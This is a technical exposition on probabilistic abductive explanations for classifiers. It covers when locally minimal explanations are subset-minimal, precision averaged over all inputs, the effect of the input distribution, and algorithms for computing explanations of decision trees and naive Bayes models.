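One-at-a-time removal always ends with a locally minimal explanation, which may contain many unnecessary features. For some models, however, every locally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal. This holds for monotone classifiers and linear models if their features are binary and independent. It holds for every classifier if we average the precision over all inputs instead of calculating it for one prediction.

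In monotone and linear models, fixing another feature can lower the precision. One-at-a-time removal still gives a subset-minimal explanation because each feature of the instance can change the precision in only one direction.

### Features that always help or always hurt

Suppose we can sort the features of an instance into two groups. Fixing a *helping* feature never lowers the precision, whatever else we have fixed, and fixing a *hurting* feature never raises it. (A feature that makes no difference can go in either group.) Now let S be a locally minimal explanation that is not subset-minimal, so that a proper subset R of S also meets the threshold δ. This leads to a contradiction:

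1. If S contained a hurting feature, we could remove it without lowering the precision, and S would not be locally minimal. So all features in S are helping.
2. Choose a feature j that is in S but not in R, and add all the other missing features to R. They are helping features, so the precision does not fall and still meets δ.
3. The enlarged set is S without j. But S is locally minimal, so S without j must miss δ.

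Arenas and colleagues prove the result for monotone classifiers in a similar way, and Subercaseaux and colleagues extend that proof to linear models. Both proofs choose R as close to S as possible. If R lacks two or more features of S, adding one that helps gives a closer set that still qualifies, so R can't have been the closest.

In the classifier that outputs 1 when the input has zero, one or three ones, the features of (1,1,1) belong to neither group, because the effect of fixing one depends on how many of the others are already fixed.

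### Monotone classifiers

Take a monotone classifier with binary, independent features and an instance in class 1. Let j be a free feature that equals 1 with probability p. Among the completions of S, let a be the share of class 1 when xⱼ = 1, and b the share when xⱼ = 0. Then

> precision(S) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

To compare a and b, we can pair each completion that has xⱼ = 0 with the one that differs only in having xⱼ = 1. If the first is in class 1, so is the second, because raising an input never lowers the output. Because the features are independent, both completions have the same weight in their respective shares, so a is at least b, and the precision of S lies between them. Fixing feature j at 1 changes the precision to a, which is never a decrease, and fixing the feature at 0 changes the precision to b, which is never an increase. For an instance in class 0, the roles of 0 and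 1 are reversed.

Arenas and colleagues state the result for the uniform distribution, but the argument works for any p as long as the features are independent. Otherwise, fixing feature j would also change the probabilities of the other features.

The classifier (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ is monotone. At (0,1,1), feature 1 is 0 and therefore hurts:

| Other fixed features | Precision with feature 1 free | Precision with feature 1 fixed at 0 |
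|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {3} | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 1 |

A subset-minimal explanation of a class 1 prediction thus contains only features that equal 1. If a monotone model approves a loan, the explanation won't include facts that counted against the applicant.

Removal also becomes faster. A single pass over this classifier's features can end at a set that is not even locally minimal, but not if we first drop all features that equal 0. The remaining features still have precision 1, because dropping hurting features can't lower it. The condition is monotone among the remaining features, so one pass is enough, and at δ = 0.7 it ends at {3} in either order. The duality with contrastive explanations also holds again if we always leave the hurting features free.

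The explanation {3} still loses precision if we also fix feature 1. But in a monotone model, we can find the lowest precision that adding features can produce with one calculation, in which we add every feature that lowers precision and none that raise it. If the result is at least δ, precision stays at least δ whichever features we add. In a general classifier, checking every combination of free features would take far longer.

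### What the algorithm still needs

Monotonicity ensures that removal ends at the right kind of set, but each step still requires a precision. Arenas and colleagues therefore assume that we can count the completions in class 1 in polynomial time. Monotone decision trees allow this, and so do monotone free binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that branches can merge. ("Free" means that no path tests the same feature twice.)

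For some other monotone classifiers, we can't calculate precision efficiently. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that counting is hard for linear models by starting from the knapsack problem of counting how many selections of items stay within a weight limit. Their linear model has only positive weights, so it is monotone, yet we can't efficiently calculate even the precision of the empty set.

### Scores in linear models

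A linear model with negative weights is not monotone, but we can make it monotone by swapping the values 0 and 1 of each feature that has a negative weight. This makes the weight positive and shifts the cutoff. It doesn't change any precision, so the result for monotone classifiers carries over. This gives the theorem of Subercaseaux and colleagues that, for linear models under any product distribution, every locally minimal explanation is subset-minimal. In a product distribution, the features are independent, but each can have its own probability of being 1.

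To tell helping from hurting features without recoding, they define a score for each feature i:

> sᵢ = wᵢ × (2xᵢ − 1) × (2c − 1),

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the instance's value and c the predicted class, 0 or 1. Each bracket is either 1 or −1. The score measures how far the total moves towards the other class if we change feature i. Features with a positive score help and those with a negative score hurt.

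Their earlier example has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a cutoff of 5 and the instance (1,0,0,1,1), and the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

Scores also make the precision easier to calculate. The instance's total of 6 exceeds the cutoff by 1, so the prediction stays the same as long as the scores of the features that differ from the instance add up to at most 1. If we fix features 1 and 3, the free features' scores are −1, 2 and −1. The sum exceeds 1 only if feature 4 changes and the other two don't. This happens in one of the eight cases, so the precision is 7/8.

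| Fixed features, highest score first | Score of the last feature | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1/4 |
| {1} | 5 | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | 3 | 7/8 |
| {1,3,4} | 2 | 1 |
| {1,3,4} and one of the others | −1 | 1 |
| all five | −1 | 1 |

Precision never falls in this order, even though two of the features hurt. Once we fix all the helping features, only negative scores are left, and no combination of changes can bring the total closer to the cutoff.

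### From subset-minimal to smallest

Under the uniform distribution, the k features with the highest scores have the highest precision of any k features. To see why, suppose a set fixes feature i and leaves feature j free, although j has the higher score. Each free feature differs from the instance with probability ½, so we can toss a coin for each. We now fix j instead and let i use j's coin. If the coin comes up "different", the total moves towards the other class by sᵢ instead of the larger sⱼ. The other coins have the same effect as before, so every outcome that kept the prediction still keeps it, and the precision can't fall. Repeating such swaps turns any set of k features into the top k.

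As a check, Subercaseaux and colleagues list all ten pairs of features in their example. The pair with the highest scores, {1,3}, has precision 7/8. The next best pair, {1,4}, has 5/8, and the pair of hurting features has only 1/8.

For a model with 1,000 features, this reduces the search from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets to 1,001. Because the precision never falls along the ranking, a binary search finds the smallest explanation by checking about ten sets, whose precisions can be estimated by sampling.

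We can also use the ranking to choose the order in which to remove features. In the example with δ = 0.5, removing features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 leaves {3,4}. This set is subset-minimal, since its precision is exactly 1/2 and neither feature reaches that alone, but it is not a smallest explanation. Removing the features with the lowest scores first leaves {1}.

The swap fails if the features have different probabilities of matching the instance, because we can then no longer use j's coin for i. Take a model with weights 1 and 10, a cutoff of 10.5 and the instance (1,1). Feature 1 is 0 with probability 0.4, and feature 2 is 0 with probability 0.1. The prediction requires both features to be 1. Fixing feature 2, which has the higher score, gives a precision of 0.6, while fixing feature 1 gives 0.9. At δ = 0.8, the smallest explanation is {1}, but taking features in order of score, highest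 first, selects both.

Adjusting the scores for these probabilities is not enough, because the better feature to fix also depends on the cutoff. If we lower the cutoff to 6, feature 2 decides the class by itself, so fixing it gives a precision of 1, compared with 0.9 for feature 1. In larger models, the better choice also depends on which other features are free. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether smallest explanations can be found efficiently for product distributions, even approximately, and expect this to require new techniques. One-at-a-time removal still gives a subset-minimal explanation in this setting if we can calculate the precisions.

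They also remark that the ranking works whenever all features have the same probability of being 1. This is not quite right, because the features need the same probability of matching the instance. The two conditions differ unless the shared probability is ½ or the instance has the same value for every feature. For example, suppose the weights are 1 and −1.1, the cutoff is 0.5, the instance is (1,0), and each feature is 1 with probability 0.01. Feature 2 has the higher score, 1.1 against 1, but fixing it gives a precision of only 0.01, because feature 1 is rarely 1. Fixing feature 1 gives a precision of 0.99.

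### Why the features must be binary

With three or more values per feature, even a monotone linear model can have a locally minimal explanation with many unnecessary features. Suppose an admissions rule adds up points from three exams. A fail counts −1, a pass 0 and a distinction 10, and the rule admits every applicant with a total of at least 0. All grades are equally likely and independent. We want to explain why an applicant with three passes got in.

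| Exams fixed at "pass" | Combinations of the other grades | Combinations leading to rejection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 27 | 7 | 20/27 ≈ 0.74 |

At δ = 0.7, only the full set and the empty set qualify. The full set is locally minimal, so one-at-a-time removal stops there immediately, even though none of the three grades is necessary.

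A pass is a middle value, so fixing an exam at "pass" can raise or lower the probability of admission. If the other two exams are already fixed at "pass", fixing the third rules out the fail that would lead to rejection. If only one of the others is fixed, the effects of fixing the third cancel out, and if neither is, fixing it rules out a distinction that would have secured admission. The proof for monotone classifiers still works when every value of the instance is the highest or lowest in its domain, which is always true of binary features. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave categorical and real-valued features to future work, and this example shows that their theorem can't be extended to them without changes.

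### Averaging the precision over all inputs

Bassan and colleagues average the precision for each input's own class over the input distribution and apply the threshold to this averaged precision, which gives a monotone condition for every classifier. A set S is an averaged explanation, which they call a global δ-sufficient reason, if its averaged precision is at least δ.

To see why the average can't fall, sort the inputs into groups that agree on S. In one group, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of the different classes. An input of class 1 has precision q₁, and a share q₁ of the group consists of such inputs, so they contribute q₁² to the group's average. Adding up the classes and averaging over the groups gives

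> averaged precision(S) = E[ Σ_c Pr(class c | values on S)² ].

This is also the probability that a random input has the same class as a second input drawn from those that agree with it on S.

Fixing one more feature splits each group into smaller ones. A class's share in the original group is the weighted average of its shares in the smaller groups. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the sum can't fall. The increase equals the variance of each class's share across the smaller groups, added up over the classes.

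For the classifier that outputs 1 for zero, one or three ones, the two measures behave differently under the uniform distribution:

| Number of fixed features | Averaged precision | Precision at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.6, one-at-a-time removal for the single instance (1,1,1) removes none of the three features, although the empty set also meets the threshold. With averaged precision, the procedure removes one feature, and each of the three pairs it can end with is subset-minimal.

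The algorithm of Bassan and colleagues always removes the feature whose removal lowers precision least. As printed, its loop stops as soon as any removal would bring precision below the threshold, but their proof only works if the loop continues until every removal would. For example, if a classifier with two features outputs x₁, the printed version never drops feature 2 at δ = 0.9, because removing feature 1 would bring precision below the threshold.

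### How fast averaged explanations can be found

For a decision tree with independent features, we can calculate the averaged precision by summing, over all pairs of leaves with the same class, the probability that two inputs agreeing on S reach those leaves. The number of pairs is at most the square of the number of leaves, or 250,000 for a tree with 500 leaves, so finding a subset-minimal averaged explanation takes polynomial time. The same problem for a single prediction is NP-hard when δ is part of the input.

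If we use a dataset as the distribution, the method works for any model whose predictions we can compute, including neural networks. We only need to group the data points by their values on S and count the classes in each group. But this can give meaningless results if a feature has a different value for every data point. For instance, a customer number puts each customer in a separate group, so it counts as an explanation of any model, with an averaged precision of 1.

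Finding a smallest averaged explanation is harder. If the features are independent, the averaged precision is *supermodular*, meaning that a feature's gain never shrinks as we fix others. In the three-feature example, the gains are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.375. Dependent features can violate this, because a feature that only correlates with the deciding one becomes useless once we fix the deciding one. Bassan and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts with the empty set and adds the feature with the largest gain. They bound how much longer its result can be than the smallest explanation. The bound depends on how much the gains grow and on the size of the dataset, so it is constant only for a fixed dataset.

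The proof also assumes that a feature is redundant if fixing it alone gains no precision. This is false for the classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. Under the uniform distribution, fixing either feature leaves the averaged precision at ½, but fixing both raises it to 1. The bound divides by the gain of a single feature, which is zero here, so it gives no guarantee.

They get a better bound for the reverse problem of finding the fewest features that, when freed, change the class with a given average probability. For independent features, this probability is *submodular*, meaning that the gain from freeing a feature never grows as more features are freed. The greedy result is then larger than the minimum by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the dataset's size. However, the features of a dataset are exactly independent only if every combination of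 their values occurs in it. With n binary features that each take both values, that requires at least 2ⁿ data points, so the factor grows at least in proportion to n. Listing all n features is also at most n times too long. The bound is therefore useful only in its more precise form, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible change to the smallest change from freeing one feature.

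### What averaging gives up

A subset-minimal averaged explanation may not be unique. At δ = 1, there is exactly one if the features are independent and every input has positive probability, and it contains every feature that ever affects the class. Bassan and colleagues show that at lower thresholds the number can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. Their example is a classifier that outputs the majority value of n binary features. If n is odd, there is a threshold at which every set of just over half the features is subset-minimal.

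More importantly, because an averaged explanation concerns no single prediction, it lists features without values, such as "income" instead of "an income below 30,000", and its precision can be very low for some inputs. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), feature 1 alone has an averaged precision of 0.8125 and is the only subset-minimal explanation at δ = 0.8. This average combines three different situations:

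| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Precision of {1} |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0, class 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 0, class 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The last row contains only the input (0,1,1). It is in class 1 because features 2 and 3 are both 1, while its value for feature 1 counts against that class. If class 1 means that the bank approves a loan, {1} would explain this applicant's approval by the one fact that counted against it.

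## How the choice of input distribution changes the explanation

A logical guarantee covers every completion, so it doesn't depend on the input distribution, but a precision below 1 depends on how probable the exceptions are. If a set of fixed features has even one exception, a distribution that puts enough probability on that exception can make the precision as low as we like. A threshold of 0.95 therefore means little unless we also specify the input distribution.

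### Four kinds of distribution

| Distribution | Assumption | Meaning of a precision of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | features are independent and all values equally likely | 95% of the completions keep the class |
| Product | features are independent, each with its own frequencies | the same, with common values counting for more |
| Empirical | future inputs resemble the records in a dataset | 95% of the matching records are in the class |
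| Learned | a statistical model fitted to the data is accurate | 95% of the matching inputs that the model expects are in the class |

Most of the theorems so far use the uniform distribution, which needs no data and lets us compute precision by counting inputs. But it gives weight to inputs that never occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, mention the common practice of encoding the month as twelve yes-or-no features. Only 12 of the 4,096 combinations select exactly one month, so more than 99.7% of the weight falls on inputs with no month or several. If we encode the month as a single feature with twelve values, these inputs disappear and precisions can change, even if the model classifies every real input as before.

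A product distribution uses realistic frequencies for each feature but still combines the values independently, so in census data it produces husbands who are not married. Adding correlations doesn't necessarily exclude impossible inputs. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical features of census records. With independent noise, 72.86% of the resulting records were physically impossible, for example because they had a negative capital gain. With noise that had the same correlations as the data, the share was 73.20%. Capital gains and losses are zero for most people, so symmetric noise makes each of them negative about half the time.

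Empirical and learned distributions can both represent dependencies between features, but they have other weaknesses.

### The same set can pass or fail

Take the classifier x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), with independent features. Let x₂ and x₃ each be 1 with probability ½, and let x₁ be 1 with probability p. If we fix x₂ at 1, the class changes only when x₁ and x₃ are both 0, so the precision is 1 − (1 − p)/2.

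| p | Precision of the empty set | Precision of {2} or {3} | Subset-minimal at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 | {1} and {2,3} |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.95 | the empty set |

The classifier and the instance are the same in every row. When x₁ = 1 is rare, only the two logical explanations remain. When it is common, class 1 is frequent enough to meet the threshold without fixing any features, so the explanation is empty. A bank that recalculates its explanations each year could therefore give a different reason for the same decision, even with the same model, because its applicants have changed.

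### Sets that match only one record

With an empirical distribution, any set of features that singles out the instance in the data has precision 1, because no other record matches the instance on those features. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) give a small example in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. The classifier outputs 1 when x₁ = 0 and ignores x₂, and the dataset contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Only the record (0,1) has x₂ = 1, so feature 2 alone explains its class with precision 1. The input (1,1), which is missing from the dataset, also has x₂ = 1 but is in class 0.

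The number of matching records falls quickly as we fix more features. In a dataset of 1,000 records with independent binary features, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, fixing ten features leaves about one other matching record on average. With 14 fixed features, there is a 94% chance that no other record matches. A dataset also covers a negligible fraction of a large input space, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* warns that explanations fitted to the dataset can miss feature interactions that appear only outside it.

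Explanations computed from a dataset can contradict each other even at δ = 1, which is impossible for logical explanations. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that recognises mammals. "Milks its young" may explain why a mouse is classified as a mammal, and "lays eggs" why an eagle is not. These explanations conflict for the platypus, which does both, but the conflict goes undetected if the dataset contains no platypus.

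A simple safeguard is to report how many records match the explanation, leaving out the instance itself. If the data are a random sample and the classifier gives every matching record the same class as the instance, we need 59 matching records to conclude with 95% confidence that the true precision is at least 0.95. We need more if we picked the feature set from many candidates because of its high precision, since some sets have high precision in the sample by chance.

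### Learning the distribution

A learned distribution can also assign probability to plausible inputs that are missing from the data. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a distribution. We can calculate the probability of any partial input in time proportional to the circuit's size.

Even so, precision is hard to compute exactly. It is already NP-hard when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models. The method therefore maximises the classifier's expected score over the completions, which it can calculate efficiently for decision trees and forests. This score also gives a lower bound on precision. Suppose the classifier predicts class 1 when its score is at least T, and no completion scores above U. Completions in the other class score below T, and the rest score at most U, so

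> expected score < T + (U − T) × precision.

With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an expected score of 0.9 means the precision is above 0.8, while an expected score of 0.6 means only that it is above 0.2.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* compares its method with anchors on images of the digits 3 and 5. The anchor software had a target precision of 0.95, but its explanations averaged only 0.66 under the learned distribution. Sets of the same size chosen with the circuit reached 0.86. The paper concludes that anchors are overconfident. However, the anchor software estimates precision on altered versions of the instance, whereas the circuit generates images that resemble the data, so the software's estimate and the 0.66 could each be correct for its own distribution. On census data with 11 features, the choice of distribution made little difference, since anchors with about two features had a precision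 of 0.98 under the learned distribution.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

We sometimes know which inputs are impossible without knowing how common the others are. Gorji and Rubin adapt logical explanations to this case by requiring only that every *possible* completion keep the class. This is the same as requiring precision 1 under a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the possible inputs. The condition is therefore still monotone, so removing features one at a time still finds a subset-minimal explanation.

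Gorji and Rubin describe a company that decides which graduates to interview based on four courses. One graduate took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation. Without constraints, the explanation of her invitation has three parts: she took probability, she took artificial intelligence and she didn't take logic. But probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, so the first part is unnecessary. Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that takes the constraints into account.

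*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts such constraints automatically, as rules that hold throughout a dataset. The rules were on average more than 99% accurate on held-out data. On one dataset, using them reduced the average size of a rule-based classifier's smallest explanations from 7.46 features to 3.65. Because a rule can still be wrong, the method also lists the rules each explanation relies on so that a person can check them.

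Constraints can also produce strange explanations. Yu and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs the majority value of three binary features, at the instance (1,1,0). Without constraints, the only abductive explanation is {1,2}. If x₃ can be 0 only when the other two features are 1, then {3} is an explanation, because x₃ = 0 implies that the other two features form a majority. Yet x₃ = 0 is the only value in the instance that counts against the prediction. This couldn't happen with independent features, because the classifier is monotone.

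### Explanations by features the classifier ignores

Cooper and Amgoud show that an explanation under constraints can consist entirely of features that the classifier does not use. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 when x₁ = 0, and the input (1,0) is impossible. At the instance (0,0), fixing x₂ = 0 guarantees the class, because x₂ = 0 implies x₁ = 0. So both {1} and {2} are abductive explanations under the constraint.

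There can be a huge number of these explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only the last of n features, but this feature is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1 in the instance, any ten of the first 20 form an explanation. This gives 184,756 explanations made up of features the classifier ignores and only one, {21}, that contains the feature it uses.

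Their solution is to compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They reject an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. In the first example, {1} covers (0,0) and (0,1), while {2} covers only (0,0), so they reject {2}. Checking this is, under standard assumptions, harder than checking the guarantee, although it takes polynomial time with a fixed dataset.

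However, coverage measures how general an explanation is, not which features the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier is x₁ OR x₂, and a third feature, which it ignores, always equals x₁ OR x₂. At (1,0,1), the set {1} covers two possible inputs and {3} covers three. Selecting by coverage therefore keeps {3} and rejects {1}, even though feature 1 is the actual cause.

### Dependent features and one-at-a-time removal

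When the threshold is below 1, dependent features can also mislead one-at-a-time removal. Consider a classifier on three binary features that simply returns x₃. Only four inputs occur:

| Input | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.7 | 1 |

At the instance (1,1,1), the set {1,2} has precision 1, because no other input has x₁ = x₂ = 1. Feature 1 alone also matches (1,0,0), so its precision is 0.5. Feature 2 alone also has precision 0.5. The empty set has precision 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

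At δ = 0.8, {1,2} is locally minimal, since removing either feature alone takes the precision below the threshold. It is not subset-minimal, because the empty set also meets the threshold. If removal starts with feature 3, it drops the only feature the classifier uses and stops at {1,2}. If it starts with feature 1 or 2, it ends at the empty set.

This classifier is monotone and linear, so if the features were independent, every locally minimal explanation would be subset-minimal. Here the features are dependent. Although the classifier ignores feature 1, fixing it first lowers the precision from 0.8 to 0.5, while fixing it after feature 2 raises the precision from 0.5 to 1. With independent features, fixing an ignored feature would never change the precision, so removal would always drop that feature.

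The problem can occur even when every input is possible. If we move a probability of 0.01 from (0,0,1) to (1,1,0), the precision of {1,2} is still 0.91, compared with 0.48 for each feature alone and 0.79 for the empty set. At δ = 0.75, {1,2} is again locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

A higher threshold removes only one of the two faults. In the original example, the empty set fails at any δ above 0.8, so {1,2} becomes subset-minimal, but it still contains only features that the classifier ignores. Averaging the precision over all inputs also removes only one fault. It makes the condition monotone for every distribution, but features 1 and 2 together determine x₃ on all four inputs, so {1,2} has an averaged precision of 1. Neither feature alone reaches 0.9, so {1,2} is a subset-minimal averaged explanation at that threshold.

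### Explaining the model or its behaviour on real inputs

Whether {1,2} is a bad explanation depends on what we want to explain. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same choice for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four features that did not include body mass index. Body mass index still received part of the credit when they conditioned on the known features, as precision does, because it correlates with features in the model. It received none when they drew the unknown features independently of the known ones.

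Precision has a similar alternative, which Bassan and colleagues use in their hardness proof for neural networks. We draw complete inputs and overwrite only the fixed features with the instance's values. Fixing a feature that the classifier ignores never changes this filled-in precision. In the example with dependent features, it is 0.8 for {1,2}, the same as for the empty set, and 1 for {3}.

Filling in also makes one-at-a-time removal work for monotone classifiers with binary features, even when the features are dependent. Overwriting a feature with 1 can't lower the output for any draw, and overwriting it with 0 can't raise it. Fixing a given feature of the instance therefore either never lowers the precision or never raises it, regardless of which other features are fixed, so every locally minimal explanation is subset-minimal. However, filling in creates unrealistic inputs. When we fix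 features 1 and 2 in the example, a fifth of the draws become (1,1,0), which never occurs in the original distribution.

The main argument for explaining the model alone is that people often want to know what would change its output. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking based on independent draws than with the one based on conditioning. Changing a feature that the model doesn't use does not lower an applicant's predicted risk.

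The opposing argument is that a model learns from realistic inputs, and its behaviour elsewhere may be arbitrary. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that matches the truth on all real data but not elsewhere. Shapley values that rely on unrealistic inputs can then be highly misleading. The paper also describes earlier work in which models based their decisions on real data entirely on a sensitive feature such as race, but behaved differently on unrealistic inputs, so the Shapley values assigned that feature no importance.

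The same trick works on precision under the uniform distribution. Suppose a bank's model uses the twelve yes-or-no features for the month, a sensitive feature s and a harmless feature t. It returns s if exactly one month is marked and t otherwise. Every real application marks exactly one month, so s decides every real case. For an applicant with s = t = 1, fixing t gives a uniform precision of 0.9985 and fixing s gives only 0.501, so at δ = 0.95 the explanation is t. Filling in the other features from realistic data would avoid this here, because overwriting s or t leaves the month valid, but it wouldn't if the explanation fixed only some of the month features.

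*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes from such problems that models should be evaluated only on realistic inputs. But *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) finds that changing a model outside the data can also manipulate conditional Shapley values, which condition on real data, even when they are calculated accurately.

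Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and this is true of precision too. If a bank tells a customer that it rejects 95% of applicants who share certain features with her, it is making a claim about real applicants, which only conditional precision under a realistic distribution can support. If the bank says that these features led its model to reject her, it also has to show that they affect the output. Comparing conditional and filled-in precision helps to tell these claims apart. For {1,2}, the conditional precision is 1, but the filled-in precision is no higher than that of the empty set, because the two features predict the class without influencing it.

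## Algorithms in use and what they achieve

How quickly we can find an explanation for a given threshold depends mainly on how quickly we can calculate precision. Programs can calculate it exactly for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, but have to estimate it for random forests and neural networks. The measurements below date from 2022 and 2023, and all of them use precision under the uniform distribution.

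### Counting completions path by path

A decision tree divides the feature space into regions, one for each path from the root to a leaf, and no input belongs to two regions. Izza and colleagues therefore count the completions on each path separately and add them up. The number on one path is a product with one factor per feature:

- A free feature contributes the number of its values that the path allows. If the path doesn't test the feature, this is all of them.
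- A fixed feature contributes 1 if the path allows the instance's value, and 0 otherwise.

Their tree with the instance (4,4,2) has five paths. If we fix only feature 3, the factors are as follows.

| Path | Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ ≥ 2 | instance's | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ = 1 | instance's | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ 2, x₃ = 2 | instance's | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
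| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ 2, x₃ = 1 | other | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The precision is 15/16. For a tree with 1,600 leaves and 16 features, calculating the precision once takes about 26,000 multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly.

One-at-a-time removal starts here with the features on the instance's path, because they guarantee the prediction. The program first calculates how much removing each feature alone would lower precision, then tries removing the features in order from the smallest drop to the largest.

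### Rounding the weights of a naive Bayes classifier

A naive Bayes classifier for two classes adds up one number for each feature value and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Each number is the logarithm of the ratio between the value's frequencies in the two classes. The classifier is therefore a linear model, except that its features can have more than two values.

Izza and colleagues round the numbers to three decimal places and convert them to whole numbers so they can count completions with a table of totals, as for linear models with small weights. For example, take four features with the values 1, 2 and 3, and a classifier that outputs 1 if their sum is at least 8. The sums from 4 to 12 occur in 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1 combinations, respectively, so 50 of the 81 inputs are in class 1. Fixing a feature shifts all totals by the same amount.

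This method is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning its running time grows with the size of the numbers, not just with how many digits they have. Each additional decimal place makes the table of totals about ten times as long. On the mushroom dataset *agaricus*, adding a fourth decimal place raised the average time per explanation from 1.3 to 10 seconds.

In one example, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young from which of five radio stations they like. One listener likes only stations 1 and 5, and the classifier predicts "young". The abductive explanation is {1,2,5}. At δ = 0.85, the removal algorithm keeps feature 1, because {2,5} has precision 6/8. It then drops feature 2, because {1,5} has precision 7/8, and keeps feature 5, because {1} has precision of only 9/16, so the result is {1,5}.

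The figure of 7/8 weights all tastes equally, but a naive Bayes classifier contains its own estimates of how common each one is. Under those estimates, {1,5} has a precision of about 0.998, because the only exception is a listener who likes all five stations.

In the experiments, the program shortened only explanations with more features than a chosen target. With a target of seven and a threshold of δ = 0.95, the average length fell from 10.3 to 5.3 features on *agaricus* and from 10.7 to 5.1 on *mushroom*, with average precisions between 0.96 and 0.97. All average times were below two seconds. On a chess dataset with 37 features, however, 36% of the explanations still had more than seven features at each of the thresholds 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90.

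### Searching for the smallest explanation

To find smallest explanations of decision trees, Izza and colleagues use a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which looks for values that meet logical and arithmetical conditions at the same time. Each feature gets a true-or-false variable that states whether it is free. This variable selects one of two numbers as the feature's factor on each path, and the solver must satisfy

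> completions in class c ≥ δ × all completions

while freeing as many features as possible. For {3} in the tree above and δ = 0.93, the condition is 15 ≥ 14.88.

Solvers often handle products of variables poorly, so a second version of the encoding replaces multiplication with repeated addition. The two versions performed similarly in preliminary tests, although the second was sometimes much larger and slower.

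Arenas and colleagues encode the problem for an ordinary satisfiability (SAT) solver, which handles only true-or-false variables. They therefore have to write the counts in binary. If all features are binary and the fixed ones agree with the path to a leaf, the number of completions that reach the leaf is 2 to the power of the number of free features *not* on that path. In binary, this is a 1 followed by zeros. A Boolean circuit adds up these numbers and compares the sum with δ × 2ᶠ, rounded up, where f is the number of free features. Since f can take only n + 1 values for n features, the encoding can list all possible results in advance. (The outline in the paper uses the free features *on* the path as the exponent. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) with nothing fixed, this would give the leaf x₁ = 1 two completions instead of four.)

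The arithmetic makes the formula much larger when δ is below 1. At δ = 1, the formula only has to ensure that no completion reaches a leaf of the wrong class, and its size is proportional to nk + |T|, where n is the number of features, k the allowed number of fixed features and |T| the size of the tree. Below 1, the bound is n²|T| + nk. With 100 features, 1,000 nodes and k = 10, these expressions give 2,000 and about 10 million. In 2025, Subercaseaux and colleagues described removing features using sampled precisions as significantly faster for trees than this exact search.

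The SMT search doesn't always find the smallest explanation, because it only considers features tested on the instance's path through the tree. For example, a tree for x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) can test x₂ first, then x₃, and x₁ only if one of them is 0. At (1,1,1), the path tests only features 2 and 3, so the search returns {2,3} at δ = 1 and misses {1}. The lengths reported for smallest explanations in the experiments may therefore be too high.

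The same encoding can check whether a locally minimal explanation is subset-minimal. We require every free feature to stay free and at least one fixed feature to become free. If the solver finds no solution, no proper subset meets the threshold. For short explanations, we could instead compute the precision of each proper subset by path counting, since a set of eight features has only 255 proper subsets.

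### Measurements on decision trees

In 2022, Izza and colleagues trained decision trees of depth at most 16 on seven public datasets and explained up to 500 predictions per dataset, on a laptop. For three precision thresholds, the table gives the average number of features left in an explanation after removing features one at a time, and the share of these explanations that were subset-minimal.

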